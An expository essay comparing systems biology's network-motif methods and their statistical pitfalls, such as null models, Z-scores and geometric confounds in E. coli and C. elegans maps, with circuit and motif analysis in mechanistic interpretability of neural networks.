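# What Systems Biology's Network Motif Research Teaches the Study of Circuits in Neural Networks

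## Two attempts to reverse-engineer networks nobody designed

Systems biology is the study of how the parts of a cell or an organism act together. From 2002 on, some systems biologists tried to read the control networks of living cells the way an engineer reads a circuit diagram. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a younger field, have a similar aim. They try to work out how the numbers inside trained neural networks, the systems behind chatbots and image classifiers, produce the networks' behaviour. Evolution built the cell's networks, and an automatic training procedure built the artificial ones. Nobody designed either kind, so researchers have to look for any underlying organization in the finished networks.

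Both fields rely on the same three methods. In motif counting, researchers count the small wiring patterns in a network to find network motifs, patterns that occur significantly more often than in comparable randomised networks. In deletion, they remove a part and see what stops working; biologists call this a knockout and interpretability researchers call it an ablation. In pruning, they keep removing parts as long as the behaviour of interest persists, to find a small set that is sufficient to produce it. Biologists began learning where such methods fail nearly two decades before interpretability researchers did.

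### A control network in a bacterium

The gut bacterium *E. coli* makes the machinery for digesting lactose at full rate only when lactose is plentiful and glucose, a better food for it, is scarce. Two proteins produce this behaviour. One, LacI, sits on the DNA beside the lactose genes and blocks the cell from reading them. When lactose enters the cell, a by-product of it binds to LacI and makes it release the DNA. The other, CRP, makes the cell read the same genes more often, but only when a small molecule called cAMP is attached to it, and cAMP builds up when glucose runs low.

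LacI and CRP are transcription factors, proteins that turn the reading of genes up or down. A transcription network maps these effects. Its nodes are genes, and an edge means that one gene's protein turns another gene up or down. On this map, the lactose system is an activating edge from CRP and a repressing edge from LacI, both ending at the lactose genes. CRP also has edges to the genes for other sugars, such as arabinose and galactose. Some transcription factors regulate the genes of other transcription factors, so signals can pass along chains and combine on the way. The map alone doesn't show how strong each effect is, how long it takes, or whether a target needs both of its regulators or just one.

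### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads move information between positions. At each token, a head assigns a weight to every earlier token and brings in a weighted mix of the information there. The MLP works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, simple units that each multiply their inputs by connection strengths, add up the results, and pass the total through a nonlinear function. Training sets these connection strengths, which are also called weights, and they stay fixed afterward.

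Neither sort of component overwrites the list of numbers. Each adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long review of the field, write the stream after layer ℓ (leaving out some rescaling steps) as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

where h₀ is the token's starting list and the other terms are what the attention heads and the MLP of each layer have added. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into probabilities for the next token. The additive form is a gift to anyone trying to take the thing apart, because a researcher can ask what each component put in.

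A feature is a direction or unit in the network's activity that represents something a person can name, such as the colour blue or the plural. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that increasing or decreasing the feature should change the model's behaviour with respect to that concept. Single neurons are the obvious candidates for features, but many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores many more features than it has neurons or dimensions. A thousand-dimensional space can hold only a thousand mutually perpendicular directions but far more that are almost perpendicular, and a network can use those if it tolerates some interference between features. The review still classes superposition as a hypothesis and cites a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons with mixed meanings appeared even though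 there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. To separate the features, researchers commonly train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, that rewrites the activity as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary.

A circuit is a part of the network's computation graph that is said to carry out a particular behaviour. The standard example is a circuit that continues repeated text. Suppose the model has read A B C A B and should predict C. An attention head in an early layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of C carries information about B. At the second B, a head in a later layer gives a high weight to positions that carry this information. It therefore attends to C and raises the probability of C as the next token. These two heads and the connection between them make up the whole circuit, at least in a small model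 with two layers and no MLPs.

An attribution graph covers a single prompt. Researchers replace the model's MLPs with a network whose units are features, run the prompt, and draw an edge wherever one active feature directly influenced another or the output. The strength of an edge is the source feature's activity multiplied by how well its output, carried along the residual stream, lines up with the direction the target feature responds to. The replacement network only approximates the MLPs, so the graph may show only part of the mechanism. A raw graph also has too many nodes and edges to read until people remove some of them.

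Researchers have not fully agreed on terms. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) reserve "circuit" for the minimal subgraph responsible for a task, a stricter definition than Barez and colleagues use. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the field also has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description", although its work is based on the belief that networks have mechanistic descriptions humans can understand.

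### Why anyone expected to understand them

That belief needs some defence, and biology supplied a good part of it. Uri Alon, a systems biologist at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, proposed that evolved networks consist of a few reusable parts. He wanted to "break the network down into elementary circuits and building blocks", as *All in the network family* quotes him, and he named engineering as the inspiration. His viewpoint article in *Science*, *Biological Networks* (2003), describes it as surprising that random tinkering had produced circuitry that follows good engineering principles. If he is right, a biologist who knows what a dozen patterns do can read a network of hundreds of genes. Alon's programme was one of several. Physics Today reviewed his textbook alongside one by Bernhard Palsson, which focuses less on principles and more on techniques for reconstructing detailed, predictive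 models of particular systems. Such models can be built whether or not biology turns out to be simple.

Interpretability researchers made a similar bet in 2020. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues claimed that studying the connections between neurons can reveal meaningful algorithms in a network's weights. They also borrowed the word "motif" for recurring patterns. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), Olah called such analogies underrated.

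John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, made the fullest case for treating Alon's success as evidence about other undesigned systems. *Book Review* (Wentworth, 2019), which discusses the second edition of Alon's textbook, opens with a story about a synthetic biologist who evolved an electronic circuit using a genetic algorithm, a program that mutates and selects candidate designs. When the biologist asked an electrical engineer what the circuit did, the engineer refused to analyse it because nobody had designed it for humans to understand. The biologist thought the same was true of all biology. Wentworth used to agree, and held the same view of deep neural networks, until Alon's book helped to change his mind.

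Some of Wentworth's evidence is statistical. Alon's map of *E. coli* has 40 cases of a transcription factor regulating its own gene, where a random network would have about one. But a network can be far from random and still be too hard for people to understand. A commenter on the review pressed Wentworth on this difference, and he answered that he meant the stronger claim, that people can understand the structure.

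The chapters on robustness support that claim more strongly. Chemical concentrations in a cell fluctuate all the time, and Alon asks which designs keep functioning anyway. For example, the ribosome, which builds proteins, has to tell the right molecule from similar wrong ones. After binding a molecule, it spends energy on a side reaction and waits; if the molecule falls off during the wait, the process starts again. Wrong molecules fall off sooner than right ones, so this apparently wasteful step filters them out and lowers the error rate from perhaps 1% to well below that. For the chemical signals that lay out an embryo's body plan, a brute-force search over possible systems found only a few tiny regions of parameter values that gave reliable patterns, and all of them used much the same mechanism. Wentworth concludes that the need for robustness forces evolution into a handful of designs,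 and that these happen to be ones people can understand.

It's less clear that this argument applies to trained networks. It depends on a pressure that rules out most designs, which chemical noise provides in a cell. A trained network runs on nearly exact arithmetic, and nothing obvious takes the place of chemical noise once training has ended.

Readers of the review also raised the problem of a selection effect. A textbook contains the mechanisms that researchers have managed to understand, so we can learn little from it about the rest. Biological mechanisms might vary enormously in how opaque they are, and whatever allowed John von Neumann to invent the field of cellular automata might be among the most opaque. Another commenter argued that the maps of these networks may be biased too. Loops and tangled connections are harder to detect than simple ones, so even a well-studied bacterium's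 network may be more tangled than its map shows.

Wentworth replied that some systems will remain not yet understood until biology is finished, and that this doesn't make them opaque. He granted that opaque systems exist, since cryptography depends on them. But people can establish that a system is understandable by understanding it, while they can never be certain that it isn't. Failed attempts are evidence of opacity, and the strength of that evidence depends on who tried and how hard. He had also declared many systems in several fields intractable himself, and had mostly been wrong. This is a fair answer to the complaint about textbooks, though he admitted that all of it was argument from the outside. It doesn't answer the complaint about missing edges, which applies directly to any method that counts patterns in a map.

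A network can also work well without legible parts. Frank (2025), in *Circuit design in biology and machine learning*, connected 20 nodes at random, fed in a signal made of three overlapping waves, and did not adjust the wiring. He fitted only a regression that predicts the signal a short time ahead from the nodes' values. It predicted well with 7 of the 20 nodes and almost perfectly with all of them. In a network like this, the individual nodes and connections may have almost no relation to what the whole network does. Training does adjust the wiring of a language model, so the example shows only that a working network doesn't necessarily have a readable structure. Frank says we mostly don't know how similar the circuits of biology and machine learning are.

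Bacteria may also have been the easy case. Frank's *Puzzles in modern biology. V. Why are genomes overwired?* describes gene control in eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, as a broadly connected web of many kinds of factors. An engineer following classical control theory would have designed something simpler.

### What each science can see and change

Alon's map of *E. coli* has 424 nodes and 519 connections. The bacterium has about 300 transcription factors and about 4,500 protein genes, so the map is partial, even allowing for nodes that stand for several neighbouring genes. Adding each further connection takes laboratory work. To see how a connection behaves over time, a biologist attaches the gene for a fluorescent protein to the control region of interest and measures how brightly living cells glow. Many responses take about as long as a cell takes to divide.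 Protein production also fluctuates by tens of per cent, so genetically identical cells give different readings.

Interpretability researchers have a much easier task. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (Olah, 2021) lists their advantages over brain scientists, and most of these are advantages over geneticists too. They can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs, without noise, and come back later to record more. They can set any neuron to any value or rewrite a single weight. They can also all study the same network. Everyone who works on the image model InceptionV1 can look up the same car-detecting neuron, whereas a laboratory animal's neurons are lost when it dies. Finally, they know every connection and its strength. *Visualizing Weights* points out that even a complete wiring diagram of a brain would only tell neuroscientists which weights are not zero.

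This lead has shrunk as models have grown. Olah could talk about studying every neuron individually because the early layers of InceptionV1 have only about 1,000 distinct neurons, whereas the feature dictionaries for language models have millions of entries. Even so, he told a neuroscience conference in Lisbon in 2026 that language models are easier to study than brains, according to an attendee's account in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026).

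Biologists have a ready-made list of nodes, which interpretability researchers lack. A gene is a stretch of DNA that codes for a product, and few people would dispute that it belongs on a map of gene control. In a transformer, the nodes could be attention heads, whole MLPs, single neurons or learned features. Hu, Jiang and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) that researchers should treat any such choice as a hypothesis to test. Learned features don't remove the need to choose, because the same activity can be split into features in more than one way. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) warns that an analysis will fail if it assumes the wrong basic units. Motif counts, deletions and pruning all start from a list of nodes, so two groups with different lists could find different motifs and different essential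 parts in the same weights.

The choice of node does affect results. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits built from three kinds of node in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Circuits of heads and MLPs were far more consistent than circuits of learned features, which were more consistent than circuits of neurons on five of six tasks. Yet neurons may be better nodes than many researchers thought when they gave up on them as too muddled. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) examined a 500-node circuit for making a verb agree with its subject across an intervening phrase, as in "the secretaries near the cars". Many of its most important neurons had roles a person could name. Those in the middle layers tracked whether the subject was singular or plural, and those in very late layers did the same for the coming verb.

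## Counting patterns in biological networks

Motif counting tests whether a small pattern appears more often in a network's wiring map than in random rewirings of the same nodes. The answer depends heavily on the rules for the rewiring. Biologists have argued about those rules since 2004, and some well-known motifs have held up much better than others.

### How the count works

Shen-Orr, Milo and colleagues introduced the method in *Network motifs in the transcriptional regulation network of Escherichia coli* (2002), which studied gene regulation in the bacterium. They added 35 transcription factors from the literature to an existing database and drew a map with 424 nodes and 577 interactions. Each node is an operon, a run of neighbouring genes that the cell reads as one unit. In 58 of the interactions, a transcription factor regulates its own gene. Later that year, Milo et al. extended the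 method to many kinds of network in *Network Motifs* (2002). They list 519 connections for the same bacterium, which equals the earlier 577 minus the 58 self-regulating interactions.

The procedure begins with a list of every possible pattern. There are 13 ways to join three nodes with arrows and 199 ways to join four. A program searches the map and counts how often each pattern occurs. One of the 13 is the feed-forward loop, in which X acts on Y, and both X and Y act on Z. For example, the transcription factor CRP regulates the gene for another transcription factor, AraC, and both regulate the genes for digesting arabinose. The map contains 40 feed-forward loops.

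To find out whether 40 is a lot, researchers need a null model, a rule for making the randomised networks against which they judge the count. Alon's group used swapping. The program picks two connections at random and exchanges their targets:

$$X_1 \to Y_1,\quad X_2 \to Y_2 \qquad\text{becomes}\qquad X_1 \to Y_2,\quad X_2 \to Y_1$$

The randomization procedure skips any swap that would duplicate an existing connection and continues until the network is thoroughly scrambled. Every node keeps its number of incoming and outgoing connections, and only its partners change. Keeping these numbers fixed matters because a few regulators have very many targets, and such a node forms many patterns however it is wired.

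Milo et al. made the test stricter for four-node patterns, since one might look unusual only because it contains a feed-forward loop. They kept swapping until each randomised network also had exactly as many copies of every three-node pattern as the real network.

The program then recounts everything in 1,000 randomised networks and computes a Z-score for each pattern:

$$Z = \frac{N_{\text{real}} - \text{mean}(N_{\text{random}})}{\text{standard deviation}(N_{\text{random}})}$$

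The randomised versions of the *E. coli* network contain 7 ± 3 feed-forward loops, so Z is (40 − 7)/3, or 11. (Milo et al. print 10; the mean and standard deviation in their table are rounded.) A high Z alone doesn't make a pattern a motif. Milo et al. set three conditions in their supplement. The probability that a randomised network has at least as many copies as the real one must be below 1%. The pattern must occur at least four times with completely different nodes. The real count must exceed the random average by more than 10%, which excludes patterns whose excess is tiny but consistent across the randomised networks.

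The 40 loops aren't independent cases, because a pair of regulators often controls several operons together. They belong to 22 systems and have only 10 different transcription factors in the X position. Nearly all of the excess comes from coherent feed-forward loops, in which the direct path from X to Z and the indirect path through Y push Z the same way. In incoherent loops, the two paths push Z opposite ways. Shen-Orr and colleagues counted 34 coherent loops against 4.4 ± 3 in randomised networks, but only 6 incoherent ones against 2.5 ± 2. The incoherent count has a P value of about 0.03, so it wouldn't pass the 1% test on its own.

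Of the 199 four-node patterns, only the bi-fan passed in *E. coli*. In this pattern, two regulators each act on the same two targets. It occurs 203 times, against 47 ± 12 in the randomised networks. The map has no feedback loops apart from genes that regulate themselves, but this is not unusual, since more than 80% of the randomised networks have none either.

### Worms, lakes and computer chips

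Milo et al. ran the same test on yeast genes, the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, seven food webs, eight electronic circuits and a set of web pages. The patterns they counted included the bi-parallel, in which X acts on two nodes that both act on a fourth, and the three-chain, in which X acts on Y and Y acts on Z.

| Network | Pattern | Real count | Randomised count | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
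| *E. coli* genes | Feed-forward loop | 40 | 7 ± 3 | 10 |
| | Bi-fan | 203 | 47 ± 12 | 13 |
| Yeast genes | Feed-forward loop | 70 | 11 ± 4 | 14 |
| | Bi-fan | 1,812 | 300 ± 40 | 41 |
| Worm neurons | Feed-forward loop | 125 | 90 ± 10 | 3.7 |
| | Bi-fan | 127 | 55 ± 13 | 5.3 |
| | Bi-parallel | 227 | 35 ± 10 | 20 |
| Little Rock Lake food web | Three-chain | 3,219 | 3,120 ± 50 | 2.1 |
| | Bi-parallel | 7,295 | 2,220 ± 210 | 25 |
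| Forward-logic chip (s15850) | Feed-forward loop | 424 | 2 ± 2 | 285 |
| | Bi-fan | 1,040 | 1 ± 1 | 1,200 |
| Digital multiplier (s838) | Three-node feedback loop | 40 | 1 ± 1 | 38 |

The evidence for motifs is stronger in some networks than in others. The *E. coli* network has almost six times as many feed-forward loops as its randomised versions, while the worm's neural network has about 40% more. The worm figure covers only the stronger connections, with at least five synapses between two neurons. The Little Rock Lake food web has 3% more three-chains than its randomised versions, which on the printed numbers is below the supplement's 10% minimum.

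The electronic circuits are the most persuasive examples, because engineers designed them and know what they do. All five forward-logic chips share the feed-forward loop, the bi-fan and the bi-parallel pattern with the worm. The three multipliers also have the bi-fan, but their other two shared motifs are feedback loops of three and four nodes. So in these circuits, the set of motifs differs by function. Milo et al. suggested that this holds widely, with networks that process information sharing one set of motifs and food webs, which carry energy, having another.

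The size of the Z-scores is not very informative, though. When Milo et al. cut the *E. coli* network into pieces of different sizes, feed-forward loops made up about the same share of three-node patterns in each piece. In randomised versions of the pieces, their share fell sharply as the pieces grew. Larger networks therefore tend to have higher Z-scores even if their makeup is the same, so the Z-scores for the chip s15850, which has more than 10,000 nodes, may partly reflect its size.

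In 2004 Milo and colleagues extended the idea of classes in a second *Science* paper, *Superfamilies of Evolved and Designed Networks*. They replaced the list of motifs in a network with a significance profile, which records how common or rare every possible pattern is relative to chance. Networks from quite different fields had similar profiles, and they grouped these networks into superfamilies.

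Random errors in the maps seemed not to matter much. The sets of motifs stayed the same when Milo et al. added, removed or rearranged 20% of the connections at random. But a reader of Wentworth's review worried that laboratory methods miss loops in particular, and the test doesn't address systematic errors of that kind.

### The objection from local wiring

The same year, four researchers at Tel Aviv University criticised the null model in *Comment on "Network Motifs"* (Artzy-Randrup et al., 2004). They pointed out that neurons in the worm connect mostly to their neighbours. Swapping connections ignores position, so in a randomised network a neuron is as likely to connect to a distant cell as to a nearby one. The test will therefore detect a difference between the real and randomised networks whether or not any pattern is useful to the animal.

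To show the effect, they built a toy network. They placed 900 nodes on a 30-by-30 grid and connected them at random, with a probability that fell with distance along a bell curve. No rule favoured any pattern. They then compared the grid with 2,000 randomised versions of itself. The feed-forward loop, the bi-fan and the bi-parallel pattern all had Z-scores above 2, the same three motifs that Milo et al. had reported for the worm. The grid also reproduced the worm's profile across all three-node patterns reasonably well, which surprised them because they hadn't set out to build a realistic model.

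The rule by which a network grows can, like geometry, produce motifs without selection for them. Artzy-Randrup et al. also grew networks by preferential attachment, in which each new node tends to connect to nodes that already have many connections. Feed-forward loops were significantly more common than expected when every edge ran from the older node to the newer one, and significantly rarer when the directions were random. Taking the Z-scores as evidence of selection would wrongly suggest that evolution had favoured the loop in the first network and opposed it in the second. Ecologists already knew that animals don't eat each other at random, so rejecting that hypothesis for food webs taught them very little.

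The criticism applies most strongly to the superfamilies. A null model based on distance might suit neurons but would make no sense for genes in a bacterium. Judging both against the same null model can make different networks look alike when the model is wrong for one of them.

Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues (2004), in *Response to comment on "network motifs"*, replied in the same issue of *Science*. Two of them soon worked out mathematically what geometry alone can produce. Itzkovitz and Alon, in *Subgraphs and network motifs in geometric networks*, considered N nodes on a grid of d dimensions, with an average of ⟨k⟩ connections each and a typical connection length R. The expected number of triangles is then

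$$\langle G_\triangle \rangle \;\propto\; \frac{N\,\langle k \rangle^3}{R^{\,d}}$$

In a random network with the same average number of edges per node, the number of triangles stays constant as N grows. So in any large enough network with local wiring, triangles become motifs, and so does every other pattern with at least as many edges as nodes. Itzkovitz and Alon thus concede the central point of the criticism. They even quote the anatomists who first mapped the worm's nervous system and had suspected that its many triangles came from dense wiring within neighbourhoods.

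But local wiring without any preferred direction should also produce one cycle for every three feed-forward loops. There are eight ways to put arrows on the three sides of a triangle. Six give a feed-forward loop, and two give a cycle in which X acts on Y, Y on Z, and Z on X. This ratio holds whatever the number of dimensions and however the probability of a connection falls off with distance. Among the worm's strong connections, Itzkovitz and Alon found 40 feed-forward loops and no cycles, when the expected number of cycles was about 13.

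Itzkovitz and Alon also tested whether geometry could explain the worm's patterns if signals mostly run one way, from sensory neurons in the head to motor neurons. They used a grid on which connections are more likely to run in one direction; an extreme bias eliminates cycles. For patterns without two-way connections, this grid matched the worm's full wiring fairly well, but it can't account for the worm's many two-way connections. It failed for the strong connections, where they compared two four-node patterns whose nodes have the same numbers of incoming and outgoing edges. The biased grid predicts a ratio of 0.8 to 1 between these patterns, but the worm's ratio is 0.08 to 1.

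So neither an undirected preference for neighbours nor a simple directed one explains the worm's wiring, but this doesn't yet show that any particular pattern is special. Itzkovitz and Alon derived their ratios from idealised grids, and they warn that the ratio of three to one changes when a few nodes have very many connections. A comparison that held each neuron's real position fixed would be a fairer test than either the swapping model or a grid. Reigl, Alon and Chklovskii made the worm test stricter in another way, by comparing each pattern's count with the number expected from the counts of smaller patterns. Some patterns of two, three and four neurons still stood out, but no five-neuron patterns did.

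Metabolic networks, which map a cell's chemical reactions, have the same problem. Beber and colleagues wrote a 2012 paper on artefacts in the motif statistics of these networks. According to *Stability from Structure*, changing the null model significantly changed the results for metabolic networks. The loosest model, which places edges at random, ignoring how many each node has, gave many infinite Z-scores. That happens when a pattern never appears in the randomised networks, so the standard deviation is zero. An infinite score looks like overwhelming evidence, but it mostly means that the null model was too weak a comparison.

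### Two results for the same 40 loops

None of this applied to the bacterium, for which nobody had proposed a geometric explanation. Konagurthu and Lesk (2008), in *On the origin of distribution patterns of motifs in biological networks*, reanalysed Shen-Orr's data. Like Shen-Orr and colleagues, they found 40 feed-forward loops and kept each node's number of incoming and outgoing connections when randomising. But their randomised networks contained 24.1 ± 12.3 loops, where Shen-Orr and colleagues had found about 7. That gives a Z-score of about 1.3, which is too low for the feed-forward loop, the best-known motif in the field, to count as a motif.

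Konagurthu and Lesk called the difference surprising but did not explain it. They repeated the test using swaps and got similar numbers. The difference can't come from definitions, because both groups define the loop the same way and agree on the real count.

The size of the data set is a clue. Konagurthu and Lesk list 577 interactions, so their file seems to include the 58 self-edges that are missing from Milo's 519. If the shuffle included these self-edges, it could swap a self-edge X → X with an ordinary edge A → B to produce X → B and A → X. Both new edges can be part of a feed-forward loop, which a self-edge can't. A → X is especially likely to be part of one, because it connects two transcription factors and every feed-forward loop needs such an edge. The randomised networks would then have up to 58 more edges that can form feed-forward loops than the real network, and so more loops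 by chance.

This would push the numbers in the right direction, but it's only an inference from the totals. Shen-Orr and colleagues also report 577 interactions and don't specify how they handled self-edges when shuffling. One of the two algorithms in Milo's supplement explicitly excludes self-edges from the randomised networks. Konagurthu and Lesk don't describe a rule against self-edges or duplicate connections. Running the shuffle with and without each rule would show whether this explanation is correct.

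Self-edges in the bacterium's map wouldn't explain the yeast results. Konagurthu and Lesk used a much larger yeast map than Milo et al., with 3,459 nodes and 7,014 interactions. It contains 997 feed-forward loops, and the randomised versions average 993.5. In the real map, 961 of the loops fall into just 114 groups that share the same X and Y. Typically X and Y are both hubs, nodes with many connections. If one hub regulates another and they have many targets in common, each common target adds a loop. Adding or removing a single edge between two hubs can therefore change the total by dozens, and the randomised counts have a standard deviation of 281.

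Bi-fan counts grow even faster. Two yeast regulators that share 119 targets account for 7,021 bi-fans, because each pair of targets forms one with the two regulators. Konagurthu and Lesk think it more sensible to count this as one large module, and to call something a bi-fan only if exactly two regulators share exactly two targets. On that definition, *E. coli* has 17 bi-fans, compared with 17.5 ± 5.5 in randomised networks. They accept that the older way of counting inflates both the real and the randomised totals, so it can't fully explain the disagreement. Still, the 1,812 bi-fans counted in yeast are not 1,812 separate pieces of evidence.

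They also pointed out that how common a type of pattern is doesn't show whether a particular loop does something important at its place in the network. A pattern that occurs once could be essential, and Milo et al. had themselves said that their method would miss patterns that matter but aren't unusually frequent.

### When the statistics themselves fail

Fodor, Brand and colleagues (2020) argued in *Intrinsic limitations in mainstream methods of identifying network motifs in biology* that the standard software would give unreliable answers even if everyone agreed on the null model.

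A Z-score corresponds to a definite probability only if the randomised counts follow a bell curve, so Milo et al. called Z a qualitative measure and estimated their probabilities directly from the 1,000 randomised networks. But that method can't measure the very small probabilities researchers need when they study larger patterns. There are over 1.5 million possible six-node patterns, so about one of them should reach a p-value of one in a million by chance. Seeing an event with a p-value of 10⁻¹⁰ even once would take about 10 billion randomised networks. The usual shortcut is to assume a bell curve and convert the Z-score.

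Fodor and colleagues plotted the pattern counts for bacterial gene networks and found shapes nothing like a bell curve. They also constructed networks in which the counts have several separate peaks, so a more extreme count can be more likely than a less extreme one. In a published analysis of fruit-fly proteins, they found a Z-score of 2,011.9. If the counts followed a bell curve, that score would correspond to a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷⁸⁹⁵⁹, but a crude calculation shows that no pattern in that network can have a probability below 10⁻²⁰⁵³⁸.

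The software also tests each pattern as if its count were independent of the others, though the counts are often correlated. In randomised versions of the *E. coli* network, Fodor and colleagues found two three-node patterns whose counts had a correlation of −0.999. Such a correlation can arise because a regulator and its two targets form a feed-forward loop if the targets are connected to each other and an open fork if they aren't. Since swapping never changes how many targets a regulator has, one more loop generally means one fewer fork. A researcher who finds that loops are common and forks are rare may therefore be reporting the same result twice.

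Their most alarming result is that repeating the same test can give very different p-values. They ran the swapping method four times on one candidate pattern in one *E. coli* network, with 10,000 randomised networks in each run, and the estimated p-value ranged from 0.011 to 10⁻²⁹. At Milo's 1% threshold, the pattern fails the test in one run and passes by many orders of magnitude in another.

This happens because the software saves time by making each sample from the previous one instead of scrambling the original network afresh. It makes some swaps, records the network, and repeats, so consecutive samples are closely related. The possible networks may also form clusters with few routes between them, and a run can stay within a handful of these. Ten thousand samples then provide only as much information as a much smaller number of independent ones.

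The alternative is to cut every connection in half and join the halves at random. After a critic pointed out biases in this method, Itzkovitz, Milo and colleagues (2004) explained in *Reply to "Comment on 'Subgraphs in random networks'"* that they had used swapping for ordinary networks because it samples more evenly. Throwing away every network that contains a forbidden connection and starting over removes the bias, but Fodor and colleagues say this is too slow to be practical for most real networks.

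They also showed that results can depend on whether one counts a pattern's occurrences or computes its share of all patterns. Programs often compute the share because it is quicker. In one constructed network, a pattern can be unusually frequent by one measure only if it is unusually rare by the other.

The *E. coli* network in these tests was a later map with 1,620 nodes and 3,885 edges, so the tests don't directly overturn the count of 40 against 7, but they do mean that nobody should rely on a p-value from a single run. To fix this, Fodor and colleagues proposed counting each pattern separately for every node it could be attached to, because the statistics of these smaller counts are well understood. They demonstrated this only for three-node patterns and a simple null model.

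### Fitting all the patterns at once

Stivala and Lomi (2021), in *Testing biological network motif significance with exponential random graph models*, avoided the shuffle. They borrowed a method from the study of social networks that assigns a probability to every possible network x:

$$\Pr(x) = \frac{1}{\kappa}\,\exp\!\left(\sum_A \theta_A\, z_A(x)\right)$$

Each z_A(x) measures how much of some structure A the network contains, such as hubs or closed triangles, and κ makes the probabilities add up to one. A program searches for the weights θ_A that make the observed network most probable. A clearly positive weight means that the network has more of that structure than expected from the other structures in the model. The program estimates all the weights together, so researchers don't have to assume that the patterns are independent.

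In the *E. coli* map, the weight for feed-forward closure was 2.9 (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 5.0). In Milo's yeast map it was 2.3 (0.5 to 4.1). The intervals are wide, but neither includes zero. The tendency toward closure in *E. coli* remained when Stivala and Lomi kept the self-edges in the network and gave them their own weight. This matters for the dispute with Konagurthu and Lesk because the tendency doesn't depend on leaving self-edges out, whatever effect they had on the shuffled counts.

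The weight describes how likely an edge is to form where it would close a chain X → Y → Z into a feed-forward loop, which is not quite what a Z-score measures. As a check, Stivala and Lomi generated 100 networks from the fitted *E. coli* model, and these had about as many loops as the real network. They then used the generated networks as a new null model for the bi-fan, which they had not included in the fit. The real bi-fan counts in both *E. coli* and yeast were far higher than in any plausible sample.

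The generated networks, by contrast, had few or no cycles of three, just like the real ones, although the models contained no term against cycles. The scarcity of cycles therefore needs no separate explanation, such as evolution avoiding them. Konagurthu and Lesk had reached the same conclusion with a simpler argument. If a hub has 2 incoming and 20 outgoing connections, an edge added at random between two of its neighbours has a 91% chance of creating a feed-forward loop and a 9% chance of creating a cycle.

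The excess of feed-forward loops and bi-fans in Alon's two gene networks is the most secure finding in the literature on counting, because it has held up under a method that shares few assumptions with the original. But Stivala and Lomi used the same maps as Milo et al., so they tested the statistics but not the data. The larger yeast map, in which Konagurthu and Lesk found 997 loops against 993.5, is still a problem for any general claim about yeast.

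The method also has limits. In yeast, Stivala and Lomi had to adjust some settings by trial and error before the model reproduced the network well, though the main result didn't depend on the exact values. They couldn't get any model with triangles to fit the wiring of the male *C. elegans*, which has 579 nodes and 5,246 connections. So they couldn't test the worm's motifs, which had started the argument over null models, in the same way as the bacterium's.

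### Adding excitation and inhibition

Milo et al. knew which of the worm's neurons connect but not whether a connection excites or inhibits its target. *Signed motif analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans neuronal network* (Szilagyi, Gulyas and colleagues, 2026) uses signs predicted from each neuron's chemical messenger and the receptors on the receiving cell. Its map of the hermaphrodite worm has 297 neurons and 3,638 connections, of which 1,555 are excitatory, 553 are inhibitory and 1,530 are of unknown sign. Labeling each connection with one of these three categories increases the number of possible three-neuron patterns from 13 to 710.

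The study's null model keeps the wiring fixed, shuffles the neurotransmitters among the neurons, and then recomputes the sign of each connection (excitatory or inhibitory). Every randomised worm therefore has exactly as many feed-forward loops as the real one, and only the signs vary. This avoids the objection about local wiring, because the neurons' positions stay fixed too. The study tests whether the signs are arranged independently of the wiring, but it can't show whether feed-forward loops themselves are common.

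Szilagyi and colleagues counted loops inside denser patterns as well as those that stand alone. They found 49 signed patterns that were significantly common and 8 that were significantly rare, though the abstract gives 56 and 1. Negative feedback had a Z-score of 5.1. Two kinds of incoherent feed-forward loop scored 4.2 and 3.1, and the coherent loop with three excitatory connections also scored 3.1. Itzkovitz and Alon found no feedback loops, but Szilagyi and colleagues did because their map includes weak connections and their count includes embedded loops.

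Because the signs are predictions, Szilagyi and colleagues tested the effect of errors by flipping 10% of them at random. Most of the common patterns stayed about as frequent, but the coherent excitatory loop became significantly less frequent, and they advise against treating it as a core feature of the worm's wiring. This loop is the signed version of the pattern that accounts for most of the excess in *E. coli*.

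They also tried a second null model, which shuffles the signs directly, without using the messengers and receptors behind them. With this model, 179 patterns were significantly common and 194 significantly rare. Nearly all of the previously common patterns were common again, but the few hundred additional significant patterns came from changing how the randomised networks were made. Two patterns were significantly common under one null model and significantly rare under the other.

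## Counting patterns in trained networks

Interpretability researchers adopted the word "motif" in 2020 without the statistical test behind it. A few people have since counted motifs in trained networks, where the choice of null model matters even more than it did in biology. Most trained networks run in one direction, from input to output. A null model that shuffles connections without preserving this direction will tend to make feed-forward loops look unusually common when they aren't.

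### A borrowed word

Olah and colleagues define a circuit motif as a recurring, abstract pattern in circuits, and they credit systems biology with the idea. Their examples, which come from the image model InceptionV1, include equivariance. The model has a family of neurons that each detect curves at a different orientation and get most of their input from simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. A simple detector excites later ones with a similar orientation and inhibits those with the opposite orientation. The arrangement of weights rotates with the curve from one neuron in the family to the next.

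Another example is "unioning over cases". Over three layers, InceptionV1 has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, and the pathways inhibit each other. Later neurons respond to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues also call superposition a motif. One neuron detects cars from windows above wheels, and the next layer spreads this signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs.

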